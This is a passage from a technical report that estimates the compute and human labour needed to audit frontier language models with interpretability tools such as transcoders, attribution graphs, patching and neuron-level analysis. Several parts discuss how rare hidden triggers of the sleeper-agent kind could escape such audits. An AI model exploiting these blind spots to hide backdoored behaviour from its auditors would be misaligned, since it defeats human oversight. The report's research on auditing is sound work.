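These savings reduce the compute needed for a given model, but whether auditing keeps pace depends more on how that compute grows from one model to the next. In a conventional model whose width d and depth L grow in proportion, the number of parameters grows as d² · L, or the cube of the width. The product d · L in the transcoder formula therefore grows as model size to the power ⅔. The rest of the growth in compute depends on how many features and training tokens the auditor adds.

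| Features | Training tokens | Power | Cost for a model 10 times larger | The same with ideal sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | fixed | ⅔ | 5 times | 2 times |
| grow with the number of neurons | grow with features | 2 | 100 times | 46 times |
| grow with the number of parameters | grow with features | 2⅔ | 460 times | 215 times |

The compute for the dictionary is best compared with the compute for training the model. A common rule for using compute efficiently, known as Chinchilla after a 2022 DeepMind model, is to increase training text in proportion to model size. Training compute then also grows with the square of model size. If the number of features grows in proportion to the number of neurons, the dictionary takes a constant share of a developer's budget, so a developer who can afford to train the model can also afford the dictionary. If it grows in proportion to the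 number of parameters, the dictionary takes a larger share with each generation.

Anthropic's two Gemma estimates closely match the middle row. From the 2B to the 9B model, the number of features grows by a factor of 2.5, tokens by 3 and compute by 18, so compute grows as about the 1.9 power of model size. This is weak evidence because the researchers chose the numbers of features rather than measuring how many the models contain.

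The table is harder to apply to mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek-V3. Adding experts raises the parameter count without changing the width or depth, so a dictionary of fixed size takes no more compute to train. But the extra experts presumably store extra knowledge, and the dictionary would need more features to cover it.

### How many features does a frontier model have?

In 2024, Anthropic extracted millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its deployed models, and described them as a small subset of the concepts the model had learned. The company wrote that the compute needed to find all the concepts with the methods of the time would "vastly exceed the compute used to train the model in the first place", but it did not give a figure.

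*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post from the same year, allows a rough estimate. It cites theory and experiments suggesting that the number of things a model can "know" grows with the square of its width. For DeepSeek-V3, the square of the width is about 51 million. If that is the number of features in the whole model, and training tokens increase in proportion, a cross-layer transcoder for all of them would take about 60% of the model's training compute. If each layer has 51 million features, the total is 3.1 billion, and the transcoder would take about 2,200 times the training compute. Ideal sparse kernels would reduce these figures to 2% and about 70 times.

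The two readings also correspond to the lower rows of the table, because the square of the width grows like the number of neurons, and the square of the width at every layer grows like the number of parameters. So how fast the cost grows depends largely on how much the features at one layer repeat those at another. The repetition in the Copenhagen example, where a chain of seven features collapsed into the first layer, is a reason for optimism. But the constant in front of the square is unknown and could change both estimates by a factor of ten or more.

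Experiments have not found a natural limit to the number of features. At the rate Zhuo and colleagues found, halving the error would require a dictionary 75 times as large. Training it would take 75 times as much compute if the number of tokens stayed the same, and more than 5,000 times as much if tokens grew in proportion to the dictionary.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) says the true number of basic features is unknown and probably very large. It also proves, under certain assumptions about the training text, that a dictionary too small to hold every feature will approximately recover the most common ones, and that a larger dictionary keeps these and adds rarer ones. A modest dictionary would therefore help an auditor explain typical behaviour, since it would cover most of what the model does on most text, but it could miss a hidden trigger, which by design is almost never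 active.

The amount and choice of training text also limit which features a transcoder can learn. In Anthropic's largest Haiku dictionary, with 30 million features and an average of 235 active per token, the average feature is active on about one token in 128,000, so it would appear around 125,000 times in 16 billion tokens. A feature that is active once in a billion tokens would appear only 16 times, which is probably too few for a transcoder to learn it. A larger dictionary would not help without more or better-chosen text.

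Released dictionaries give a rough idea of how much compute and storage developers have been willing to use. For the first Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders, Google DeepMind (2024) used compute equal to about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B and stored about 20 pebibytes of model activity. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters for it, and says it is, to its knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab.

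For the 27-billion-parameter model, the widest set of transcoders that covers every layer has about 262,000 features per layer, or roughly 16 million in total. Dictionaries with a million features exist only for a few layers. The trillion parameters are also spread over many separate dictionaries for five models, while the smaller DeepSeek-V3 transcoder above would alone need nearly seven trillion.

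### The cost of one trace

Once a dictionary exists, the cost of a trace depends mainly on the number of active features. There are about a hundred per token, so the number of nodes in the graph grows in proportion to the length of the text. An edge can run only from an earlier layer to a later one, and only from the same or an earlier token position. Around a quarter of all ordered pairs of nodes meet both conditions, which makes the number of possible edges

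edges ≈ ¼ · (100 · n)²

for a text of n tokens.

To calculate the edges, the software runs one backward pass through the frozen model for each node, which gives the influence of every earlier node on that one. Ameisen and colleagues note that these passes account for most of the compute. Assuming a backward pass takes 2 FLOPs per active model parameter per token, a trace of DeepSeek-V3 would require roughly the following amount of compute.

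| | 20-token prompt | 10,000-token reasoning transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Active features, and so backward passes | 2,000 | 1 million |
| Possible edges | 1 million | 250 billion |
| Compute | 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs | 7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs |
| H100 time at half speed | 6 seconds | 410 hours |

The transcript is 500 times longer than the prompt and takes 250,000 times as much compute. The compute figures are somewhat high, because these backward passes stop at the MLP layers and many cover only part of the text. But the feature count may be too low. At Haiku's average of 235 active features per token, the compute would more than double and the number of edges would rise more than fivefold.

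For text of a fixed length, the compute needed for a trace grows with the number of parameters the model uses per token multiplied by the number of active features. If the number of active features stays in the low hundreds, as Anthropic intended when it set the penalty on them, compute grows roughly in proportion to the parameters used per token.

Tracing a long transcript in full also takes less compute than tracing each output token separately. In the frozen model, the influence of one feature on another does not depend on which output token the auditor wants to explain. The million backward passes therefore provide the edges for all 10,000 output tokens, and each further output token needs only about one more pass. Pruning must still be done separately for each token, since a feature that matters for one may not matter for the next.

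If the auditor cares about a single token, the software can start from the output and follow only the most influential features. With a limit of 7,500 features, which *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used, tracing the 10,000-token transcript would take about 3 H100 hours. More than 99% of the active features would remain unexplored, and the auditor would depend on early estimates of influence to pick the right ones.

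None of this includes explaining why attention heads attended to particular positions. The method of Kamath and colleagues produces about 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of token positions. A 10,000-token transcript has about 50 million pairs of positions, which gives 5 × 10¹¹ feature pairs per head, and DeepSeek-V3 has 7,808 heads. An auditor could therefore examine only a few chosen heads and positions.

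### Patching, gradients and regression

Activation patching, an older way to find circuits than tracing with a transcoder, tests a component directly. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as one that mentions Dallas and one that mentions Oakland, then copies one component's activity from the second run into the first and sees how the output changes. This measures the component's causal effect in the original model. But each component needs its own run, and so does each connection if the researcher wants to test those too.

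For the 20-token prompt above, testing a million edges separately would take a little under one H100 hour. For the 10,000-token transcript, testing 250 billion edges would take about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, more than 50 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

Gradient methods, usually called attribution patching, estimate all of these effects at once:

effect of a swap ≈ (activity in run 2 − activity in run 1) × (gradient of the output with respect to that activity)

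Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many components the model has. It assumes that the model's output changes linearly as activations are swapped, so the estimate can be wrong when a swap is large enough to break that assumption. Integrated gradients refines the estimate by averaging the gradient over several points between the two runs.

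Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, drop the backward pass as well. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the model's activity on many inputs and fits a regression that predicts each component's activity from that of earlier components, with a penalty that sets weak connections to zero. They tested it on 17 tasks, 16 of them in small transformers whose circuits the benchmark's creators had built in.

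| Method | Mean time per task | Mean number of wrong edges |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 33.7 seconds | 3.61 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 49.1 seconds | 2.98 |
| CircuitLasso | 16.3 seconds | 3.16 |

The advantage was larger on Gemma-2-9B. CircuitLasso took 107 seconds to find gender-related features and remove them from a profession classifier, while an intervention-based method took 908 seconds. Neither figure includes the time people spent interpreting the features. Gemma-2-9B is about 130 times larger than Pythia-70M, but both methods took only about three times as long on it.

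That is encouraging for scaling, but the Gemma test ranked features at a single layer and did not recover a whole circuit. To connect features in two layers, the regression needs a coefficient for every pair of features, one from each layer. With 30 million features spread evenly over DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers, each pair of layers would need about 240 billion coefficients and all the pairs together more than 400 trillion, so an auditor would have to narrow down the features first.

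A regression on recorded activity also cannot distinguish causation from correlation. In GPT-2 Small, Yin and colleagues found a link between a feature for hunger or thirst and one for words ending in "-self", which they attribute to the two appearing together in the training text. About 81% of CircuitLasso's errors on the benchmark were missed edges, which matter more to an auditor looking for a hidden pathway than to a researcher who wants the main outline. The method normally produces one circuit for a whole task, so it is better suited to studying a general ability than to explaining why a model gave a particular answer.

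### What complexity theory says about finding circuits

All of these methods are heuristics. They return a plausible circuit without proving that it is the smallest or that it works on untested inputs. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how hard it would be to provide these guarantees for the kind of network found in a transformer's MLP layers.

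One of their problems is to find a set of at most u neurons that reproduces the network's output on a given input without the rest of the network. This problem is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only as a power of the network's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Trying every combination is infeasible, since a network of 1,000 neurons has about 10³⁰¹ subsets. The problem remains intractable even for shallow networks. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within some fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

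If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, the problem falls into a class that computer scientists believe is even harder. The algorithm has to find a circuit and also show that no input makes it differ from the network. A complete audit would need this kind of guarantee.

Adolfi and colleagues also found an easier problem that an algorithm can solve efficiently, which is to find a quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be essential, but it may also include any number of unnecessary ones. They suggest that existing automated methods, which remove one component at a time and check whether the behaviour persists, succeed because they in effect solve this easier problem.

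*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) estimates how many checks it takes to find a circuit under looser and stricter standards. For a graph with a million components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about 20 checks, because the algorithm can halve the search at each step. If every remaining component has to be essential, the paper's algorithm may need about a trillion checks, because the number can grow with the square of the graph's size.

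Even that standard can mislead. In one of their examples, a network's output equals its second input. The circuit has one part that passes on the second input and two parts that each add the first input and so cancel each other out. Removing any single part breaks the circuit, but removing both cancelling parts leaves it working. An auditor who tested parts one at a time would wrongly conclude that all three were necessary.

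Hadad and colleagues also prove that the circuit matches the model over a continuous range of inputs around each example, a much stronger check than usual. In their tests, tiny changes to the input broke circuits found by ordinary sampling. They demonstrated the method on standard vision models from research on network verification, which are far smaller than a frontier language model. Each proof takes much more compute than running the network.

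NP-hardness describes the worst case. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast method works on every possible network, but the structure of trained networks could make good circuits easy to find. Programs for other NP-complete problems routinely solve large practical cases, and Adolfi and colleagues show that some circuit problems can be translated into a form those programs accept. They are less hopeful that trained networks are easy cases in general. Existing methods often disagree with one another and return circuits that fail outside the test data, which Adolfi and colleagues take as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

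## Are larger models harder to understand?

An auditor who can trace a frontier model still has to interpret the trace. In 2023, DeepMind researchers tested how far this was possible on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model far larger than those used in most earlier circuit studies. They studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, in particular how it picks the letter of the right answer.

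The usual techniques, including activation patching, still worked on Chinchilla. They identified a small set of attention heads and MLP layers that were mostly responsible for choosing the answer letter. Explaining these components was harder. Some heads seemed to track an option's position in the list, such as "second item", which fitted ordinary questions with options A to D. When the researchers replaced the letters with random labels, this only partly explained the heads' behaviour. Because the study covered one model, it could not show whether Chinchilla's size caused this difficulty. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, calls the evidence mixed and notes that the field generally assumes circuit analysis gets harder as models grow.

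### Why size might make a model harder to read

A larger model probably stores more features, so an auditor has more to label. It may also split concepts into narrower features, which the auditor then has to group. More layers allow longer chains of steps, and in Anthropic's tests of circuit tracing, the replacement model that stood in for the original drifted further from it with each layer.

Larger models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. A written step gives the auditor an intermediate result to compare with the trace. If the model goes straight from question to answer, the auditor has to recover every step from its internal activity. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* adds that models in real use have mixture-of-experts layers, reason over many steps and call tools, unlike the small models researchers often practise on.

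Counting neurons can exaggerate how much harder larger models are to understand. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) examined Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text. An auditor can ignore these neurons when explaining ordinary behaviour, but not when looking for a hidden trigger.

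### Goodfire's case for reading neurons directly

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata works at Goodfire and helped develop neuron-level interpretability at OpenAI. If the essay is right, an auditor could study a model's own neurons without training a dictionary. Two auditors of the same model would also start from the same units, whereas many transcoder features change from one training run to the next.

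The essay's main estimate concerns neuron "poles". In recent models, an MLP neuron computes two numbers from the running total and multiplies them:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU is a function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones almost to zero. The "up" value can be positive or negative, so the activation can be too, and the neuron either adds its fixed output direction to the running total or subtracts it. Each sign of the activation is called a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

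Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so the 2–4% is 65,000 to 130,000 poles. A neuron could also have two unrelated functions, one per pole, and both poles would still count as clean. The essay reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but gives no figures, although these results matter most for an audit of a frontier model.

The percentages also depend on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it, and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says the figures give only a broad indication.

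These estimates are also hard to compare with older ones. In a 2023 OpenAI project, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the neurons of a GPT-2 model. According to the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, these explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. That test measured how well a description matched a neuron's activity, whereas the new estimate counts a neuron's functions. The difference between 1.7% and 90% therefore doesn't measure how much easier models have become to understand.

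### The dispute over superposition

Cammarata's argument starts with InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars and became a standard example of polysemanticity. MIT Technology Review, as summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), reports Cammarata's new interpretation that the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

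Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer seemed interpretable at first. When Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of them became easy to interpret. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, and larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. On this account, a larger network has more neurons to describe, but each is more specific and no harder to understand.

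Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity in language models to "recursive generalization". During training, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think the things it detects are unrelated.

Earlier work on InceptionV1 is a reason for caution. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set. The autoencoders also separated some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. At least some of the network's features were therefore not apparent by examining its neurons one at a time.

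The two sides may also be describing different parts of the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that superposition occurs in the running total but not in the neurons. Linsefors reasons that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the running total needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Qwen3-32B, for example, 1.6 million neurons all write to a running total of only 5,120 numbers. If Linsefors is right, each neuron could be legible while the signals between neurons still overlapped. Goodfire's results would then count against superposition as an explanation of messy neurons, but not against superposition in general.

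### Testing the neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published a month after the essay, is a more formal study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. Cammarata is a co-author, and everyone on the paper works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability and so has a commercial interest in showing that models are legible. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

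The study first measured how many neurons the model can do without. The experts that each layer selects for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%.

The researchers call the effect on capabilities modest. In a scaling law that OpenAI published in 2020, loss falls as about the 0.05 power of training compute. By that law, a 2.9% rise in loss is roughly what a developer would get by cutting training compute by 40%. An average can also hide damage on rare inputs, since it would rise by the same 2.9% if the loss nearly quadrupled on 1% of otherwise typical tokens and did not change on the rest.

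The 92.2% figure also leaves out the shared expert, a group of neurons that processes every token and that the researchers left unchanged. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) includes those neurons and finds that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%.

Tigges and colleagues next traced what activates each neuron and which later neurons use its output, then grouped these roles. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others. Neurons exerted most of their influence when their activation was above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The descriptions are also most precise at these extremes, and much less informative about the weaker activity in between.

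Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The predictions were 95% accurate at distinguishing passages where the neuron fired from random text. This is an easy test because random text seldom mentions Colorado, so a description as vague as "American places" would do well for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. Passages about Utah or Wyoming would be a harder test.

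The 95% figure is even less impressive when a neuron rarely fires strongly. Suppose it does so in one passage out of 1,000, and the predictions are wrong 5% of the time whether or not it does. Across 1,000 passages, the method would have a 95% chance of finding the one real case but would also raise about 50 false alarms.

A stricter test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's activity token by token. The researchers switched the neuron off and substituted the simulated values. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that substitution could repair. The agents also wrote text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which suggests that the descriptions are at least partly right about what the neurons respond to.

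Baselines matter here because interpretability methods can find patterns where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) notes that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random, untrained parameters. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people.

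The choice of test text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests trying the method on gibberish, on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and on attempts to get past the model's safeguards. Haiku's transcoder failed on a scrambled request of this kind. Using neurons avoids that failure because it doesn't require training a substitute for them, but a description based on ordinary text may still be wrong about what a neuron does on scrambled text.

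### How the number of active neurons grows

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model, so they cannot show what happens as models grow. inneratom-ai ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. The last column of the table is calculated from the model sizes and neuron counts.

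| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Growth as a power of model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 0.57 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 0.43 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 0.24 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons they need still rises, but more slowly than the model's size. At Gemma's rate, the highest of the four, a model ten times larger needs about 4.5 times as many neurons per token. This is fairly good news for auditing, although none of these models is close to the size of a frontier model.

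Mixture-of-experts models may look easier to understand than they are. Their neurons seem unusually selective, but each expert processes only the tokens that the model's router sends it. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens in two such models with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model Goodfire studied, whose router depends much less on what the token is.

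### Circuits made of neurons

Independent evidence that neurons can make good circuits came before Goodfire's essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), mostly at the research lab Transluce, studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with about 459,000 neurons. For example, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents".

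To test a circuit, the researchers kept its neurons as they were and set all the others to their average activity. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained:

faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − baseline) / (preference in the full model − baseline)

The baseline is the preference when every neuron is set to its average. About 200 neurons gave a faithfulness close to 1, and setting only those neurons to their averages removed nearly all of the preference.

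Earlier studies had found much larger neuron circuits, partly because they counted each of an MLP layer's outputs as a neuron, though each output mixes the effects of many neurons. Measuring the neurons before that mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's influence, which needs one backward pass instead of ten, closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example in Llama and found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state.

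But choosing between a singular and a plural verb is a very narrow task. OLMo 7B, a model of similar size, needs about 105,000 neurons per token to keep its general predictions nearly unchanged, roughly 500 times as many as the agreement circuit uses. The small circuits show that an auditor who already has a specific question may need to read only a few hundred neurons.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) make a further case for neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper written for the Anthropic Fellows Program. They examine both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to seemingly unrelated prompts about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds the token "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. The automated description of what activates the neuron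 does not mention the name.

In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which should make long circuits easier to follow. But changing a single neuron rarely made the model get a fact wrong, because the model reached the fact by several routes. An auditor can read each route but can't conclude from finding one that there are no others.

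### Does the type of attention matter more than size?

None of the neuron studies explains why an attention head attends to one token rather than another. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models. In Pythia, every head has its own queries, keys and values (the values are the information a head moves). Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory.

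The study switched off attention heads in order of importance until performance had fallen by 80%. If this took only a few heads, the circuit is concentrated in them.

| Task | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Work out who receives an object | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Continue a repeated sequence | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Recall a fact | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

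A model's family predicts these numbers better than its size does. Venkatesh concludes that large models could be easier to analyse than people assume, because most frontier models share keys and values in a similar way.

However, the comparison favours Qwen2.5 because switching off one shared set of keys and values affects every query head that uses it, six in the 1.5B model and seven in the 7B. On repeated sequences, six removals could therefore disable up to 36 query heads in the 1.5B model and 42 in the 7B, more than the 22 and 28 that had to be removed in Pythia. For factual recall, a large gap remains even after counting query heads this way.

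In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the decisive head for recalling facts and for working out who receives an object is in the first layer. A head whose removal breaks both tasks is easy to find, but it may explain little about how the model performs either, because much of the later computation may depend on that layer.

The six models also come from only two families, so the study has just one example of each kind of attention. The families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, differ in training text, tokenizer and training recipe too, and the fact questions used a different prompt format for each. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models trained with and without it. The results do show that circuits don't always spread out as models grow, at least up to 7 billion parameters.

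### Training models to be legible

Developers could also train models to be easier to audit. OpenAI tried this in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a model's weights to zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, the researchers could then isolate circuits whose neurons often matched natural concepts and whose connections were easy to follow.

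At a given size, a model with sparser weights is easier to understand but performs worse. Larger sparse models offered a better trade-off, but OpenAI had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for every token, at least several hundred times as many. A developer would have to give up a great deal of performance to deploy an interpretable sparse model, and is unlikely to do so while competitors don't. OpenAI also reported early attempts to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones, but an auditor would then again be studying a substitute for the deployed model.

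### From single neurons to the whole model

Even if Goodfire is right and an auditor could get an accurate description of every neuron, the sleeper-agent experiment suggests that this might not be enough. A model with that trigger could have a neuron for the year 2024, several for writing code and several for security flaws, which any model needs to recognise bugs. None of these descriptions would look suspicious, because the fault would be in how the neurons are connected.

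The number of possible connections between neurons grows faster than the number of neurons. The 14,000 neurons that the smallest Gemma 3 model needs for a token form about 100 million pairs, and the 286,000 that the largest needs form about 41 billion. The largest model is 100 times larger and needs 20 times as many neurons, but those neurons form more than 400 times as many pairs. Most pairs probably matter little for any given output, as the small agreement circuit suggests. But Arora and colleagues found that circuit by looking for the difference between a singular and a plural verb, and an auditor searching for an unknown fault does not know what difference to look for.

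Critics of the October essay have made similar points. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, whom *Media Monitor* quotes indirectly, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. That figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because researchers could describe most of a model's parts and still explain very little of what those parts do together. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly.

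Neuron descriptions can be useful without a full explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

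testingthewaters proposes a simple test for anything more ambitious, which is whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Goodfire's 95% is for predicting when a single neuron fires. An audit would need to predict what the model does when hundreds of thousands of them are active at once.

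## How much human reading does a trace need, and can AI agents do it?

An attribution graph explains little until somebody reads it. Anthropic estimated that this takes a few hours for a prompt of tens of words. It added that modern models' reasoning runs to thousands of words, and that handling it would require a better method and perhaps AI help with reading the graphs.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gives a similar figure of one to two researcher-hours to annotate one graph fully. It cites Anthropic's study of Haiku for that figure, so the two are not independent, and both look like working estimates rather than the results of a timed trial. Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight on about a quarter of their prompts. At two hours per prompt, each satisfying explanation would have taken about eight hours, if the failed traces took as long as the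 successful ones.

### Where the hours go

The tracer spends their time labelling features, grouping them into supernodes and testing the resulting hypothesis in the original model. They usually have to alternate between labelling and grouping, because a label that looked right on its own may make no sense next to its neighbours.

The amount of reading depends on how heavily the tracer prunes the graph. For short prompts in Gemma 2 2B, Patel and colleagues kept 40 to 80 features with heavy pruning and about 585 with lighter pruning. Birardi and Paulo point out in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* that cross-layer transcoders can leave thousands of nodes even for short prompts.

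Two rough estimates, both this report's own, show what these hours mean for a larger audit:

1,000 output tokens × 2 hours = 2,000 hours = 1 person-year

30 million features × 1 minute = 500,000 hours = 250 person-years

The first estimate is for tracing every token of a single 1,000-token answer. It may be too high, because neighbouring tokens share many features and each feature needs to be labelled only once. It may also be too low, because the two-hour figure comes from short prompts, and the last token of a long answer can depend on everything before it.

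The second estimate is for labelling each feature once in a dictionary the size of Anthropic's largest for Haiku. One minute per feature is optimistic. People who annotated 15 reference graphs by hand grouped about 34 features per graph, which at one to two hours per graph is roughly two to four minutes per feature. The estimate also excludes time for studying how the features connect.

To label the dictionary within the 3.5 months or so between large steps at the frontier, an auditor would need about 860 people.

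The labelling work grows more slowly than the compute for training the dictionary. A conventional model ten times larger needs about 4.6 times as many labels if the number of features grows with the number of neurons, and ten times as many if it grows with the number of parameters. The work would still require several thousand trained tracers, so auditing at this scale depends on automation.

### Letting a language model sort the features

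Patel and colleagues tried a very simple form of automation. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini described each feature based on five passages that activated it and the tokens that the feature promoted or suppressed. The same model then used these descriptions to sort the 50 most influential features into named supernodes. It went through the remaining features in batches of 50, then merged supernodes that meant the same thing and dropped irrelevant ones.

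On the 15 reference graphs, the researchers compared these automatic groups with the human ones. A language model was given a group's description and ten feature descriptions, and had to pick the one feature that belonged to the group. It was right 81% of the time for the automatic groups and 67% for the human groups. When it had to pick out passages that activated a group's features, it scored about 82% for both. The first test favours the automatic method because GPT-5 mini had formed its groups by reading the same kind of descriptions, and features whose descriptions fit together don't necessarily do the same job.

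A second experiment used 100 two-step questions like the Dallas one, 50 with a US state as the intermediate step and 50 with a country. The pipeline found a supernode for that step in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the graph contained the features but the pipeline missed them. Suppressing the supernodes made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

This is a good result for a method that needs few resources, but the researchers knew in advance what the missing step was. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the known mechanism, which is more intricate. The pipeline also ignores where in the model and the prompt each feature was active, and which features influenced which, so it discards most of the information that a graph adds to a list of features.

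An auditor looking for an unknown problem would need something closer to the paper's last experiment. The researchers traced 1,000 Wikipedia snippets of one or two sentences each and had a language model rate how interesting the annotated graphs were. They reviewed ten by hand and found two interesting. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and many of the active features concerned rivers although the text had not mentioned water. When sampled further, Gemma produced "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead. Finding two interesting graphs in ten is a good use of reviewers' time. But nobody reviewed the other 990, so the experiment doesn't show how many interesting graphs the filter missed, which is what an auditor would most need to know.

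### Measuring what a feature does in the prompt

A label based on the text that most strongly activates a feature may not describe what the feature does in a particular prompt. Birardi and Paulo's probe prompting method tries to fix this by testing features on sentences written for the purpose. For the Dallas prompt, a language model proposes concepts such as Dallas, Texas and "capital", and a person approves the list. The software then runs short probes such as "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas" and records where each feature is most active. A feature that peaks on "Dallas" across probes probably represents the city, while one that peaks on "is" just before "Austin" more likely promotes the answer.

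Early tests covered five short prompts in Gemma 2 2B. The features the method kept had an average completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.54, compared with 0.90 and 0.70 for the full pruned graphs. These scores depend almost entirely on which features the method keeps, so they are not evidence that it groups them correctly. When the tester changed the city in the prompt, about 64% of the features carried over, with far more carrying over in early layers than in late ones. English probes failed on a French version of another prompt, and getting usable groups took French probes and some manual adjustment. An auditor would therefore need to know a lot about the text before choosing the probes.

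Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, do without probes. Their system, released in April 2026, measures what each neuron does in the prompt itself. It calculates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to the score of each likely output token. Two neurons belong together if they are alike in both respects:

similarity = 2 · A · C / (A + C)

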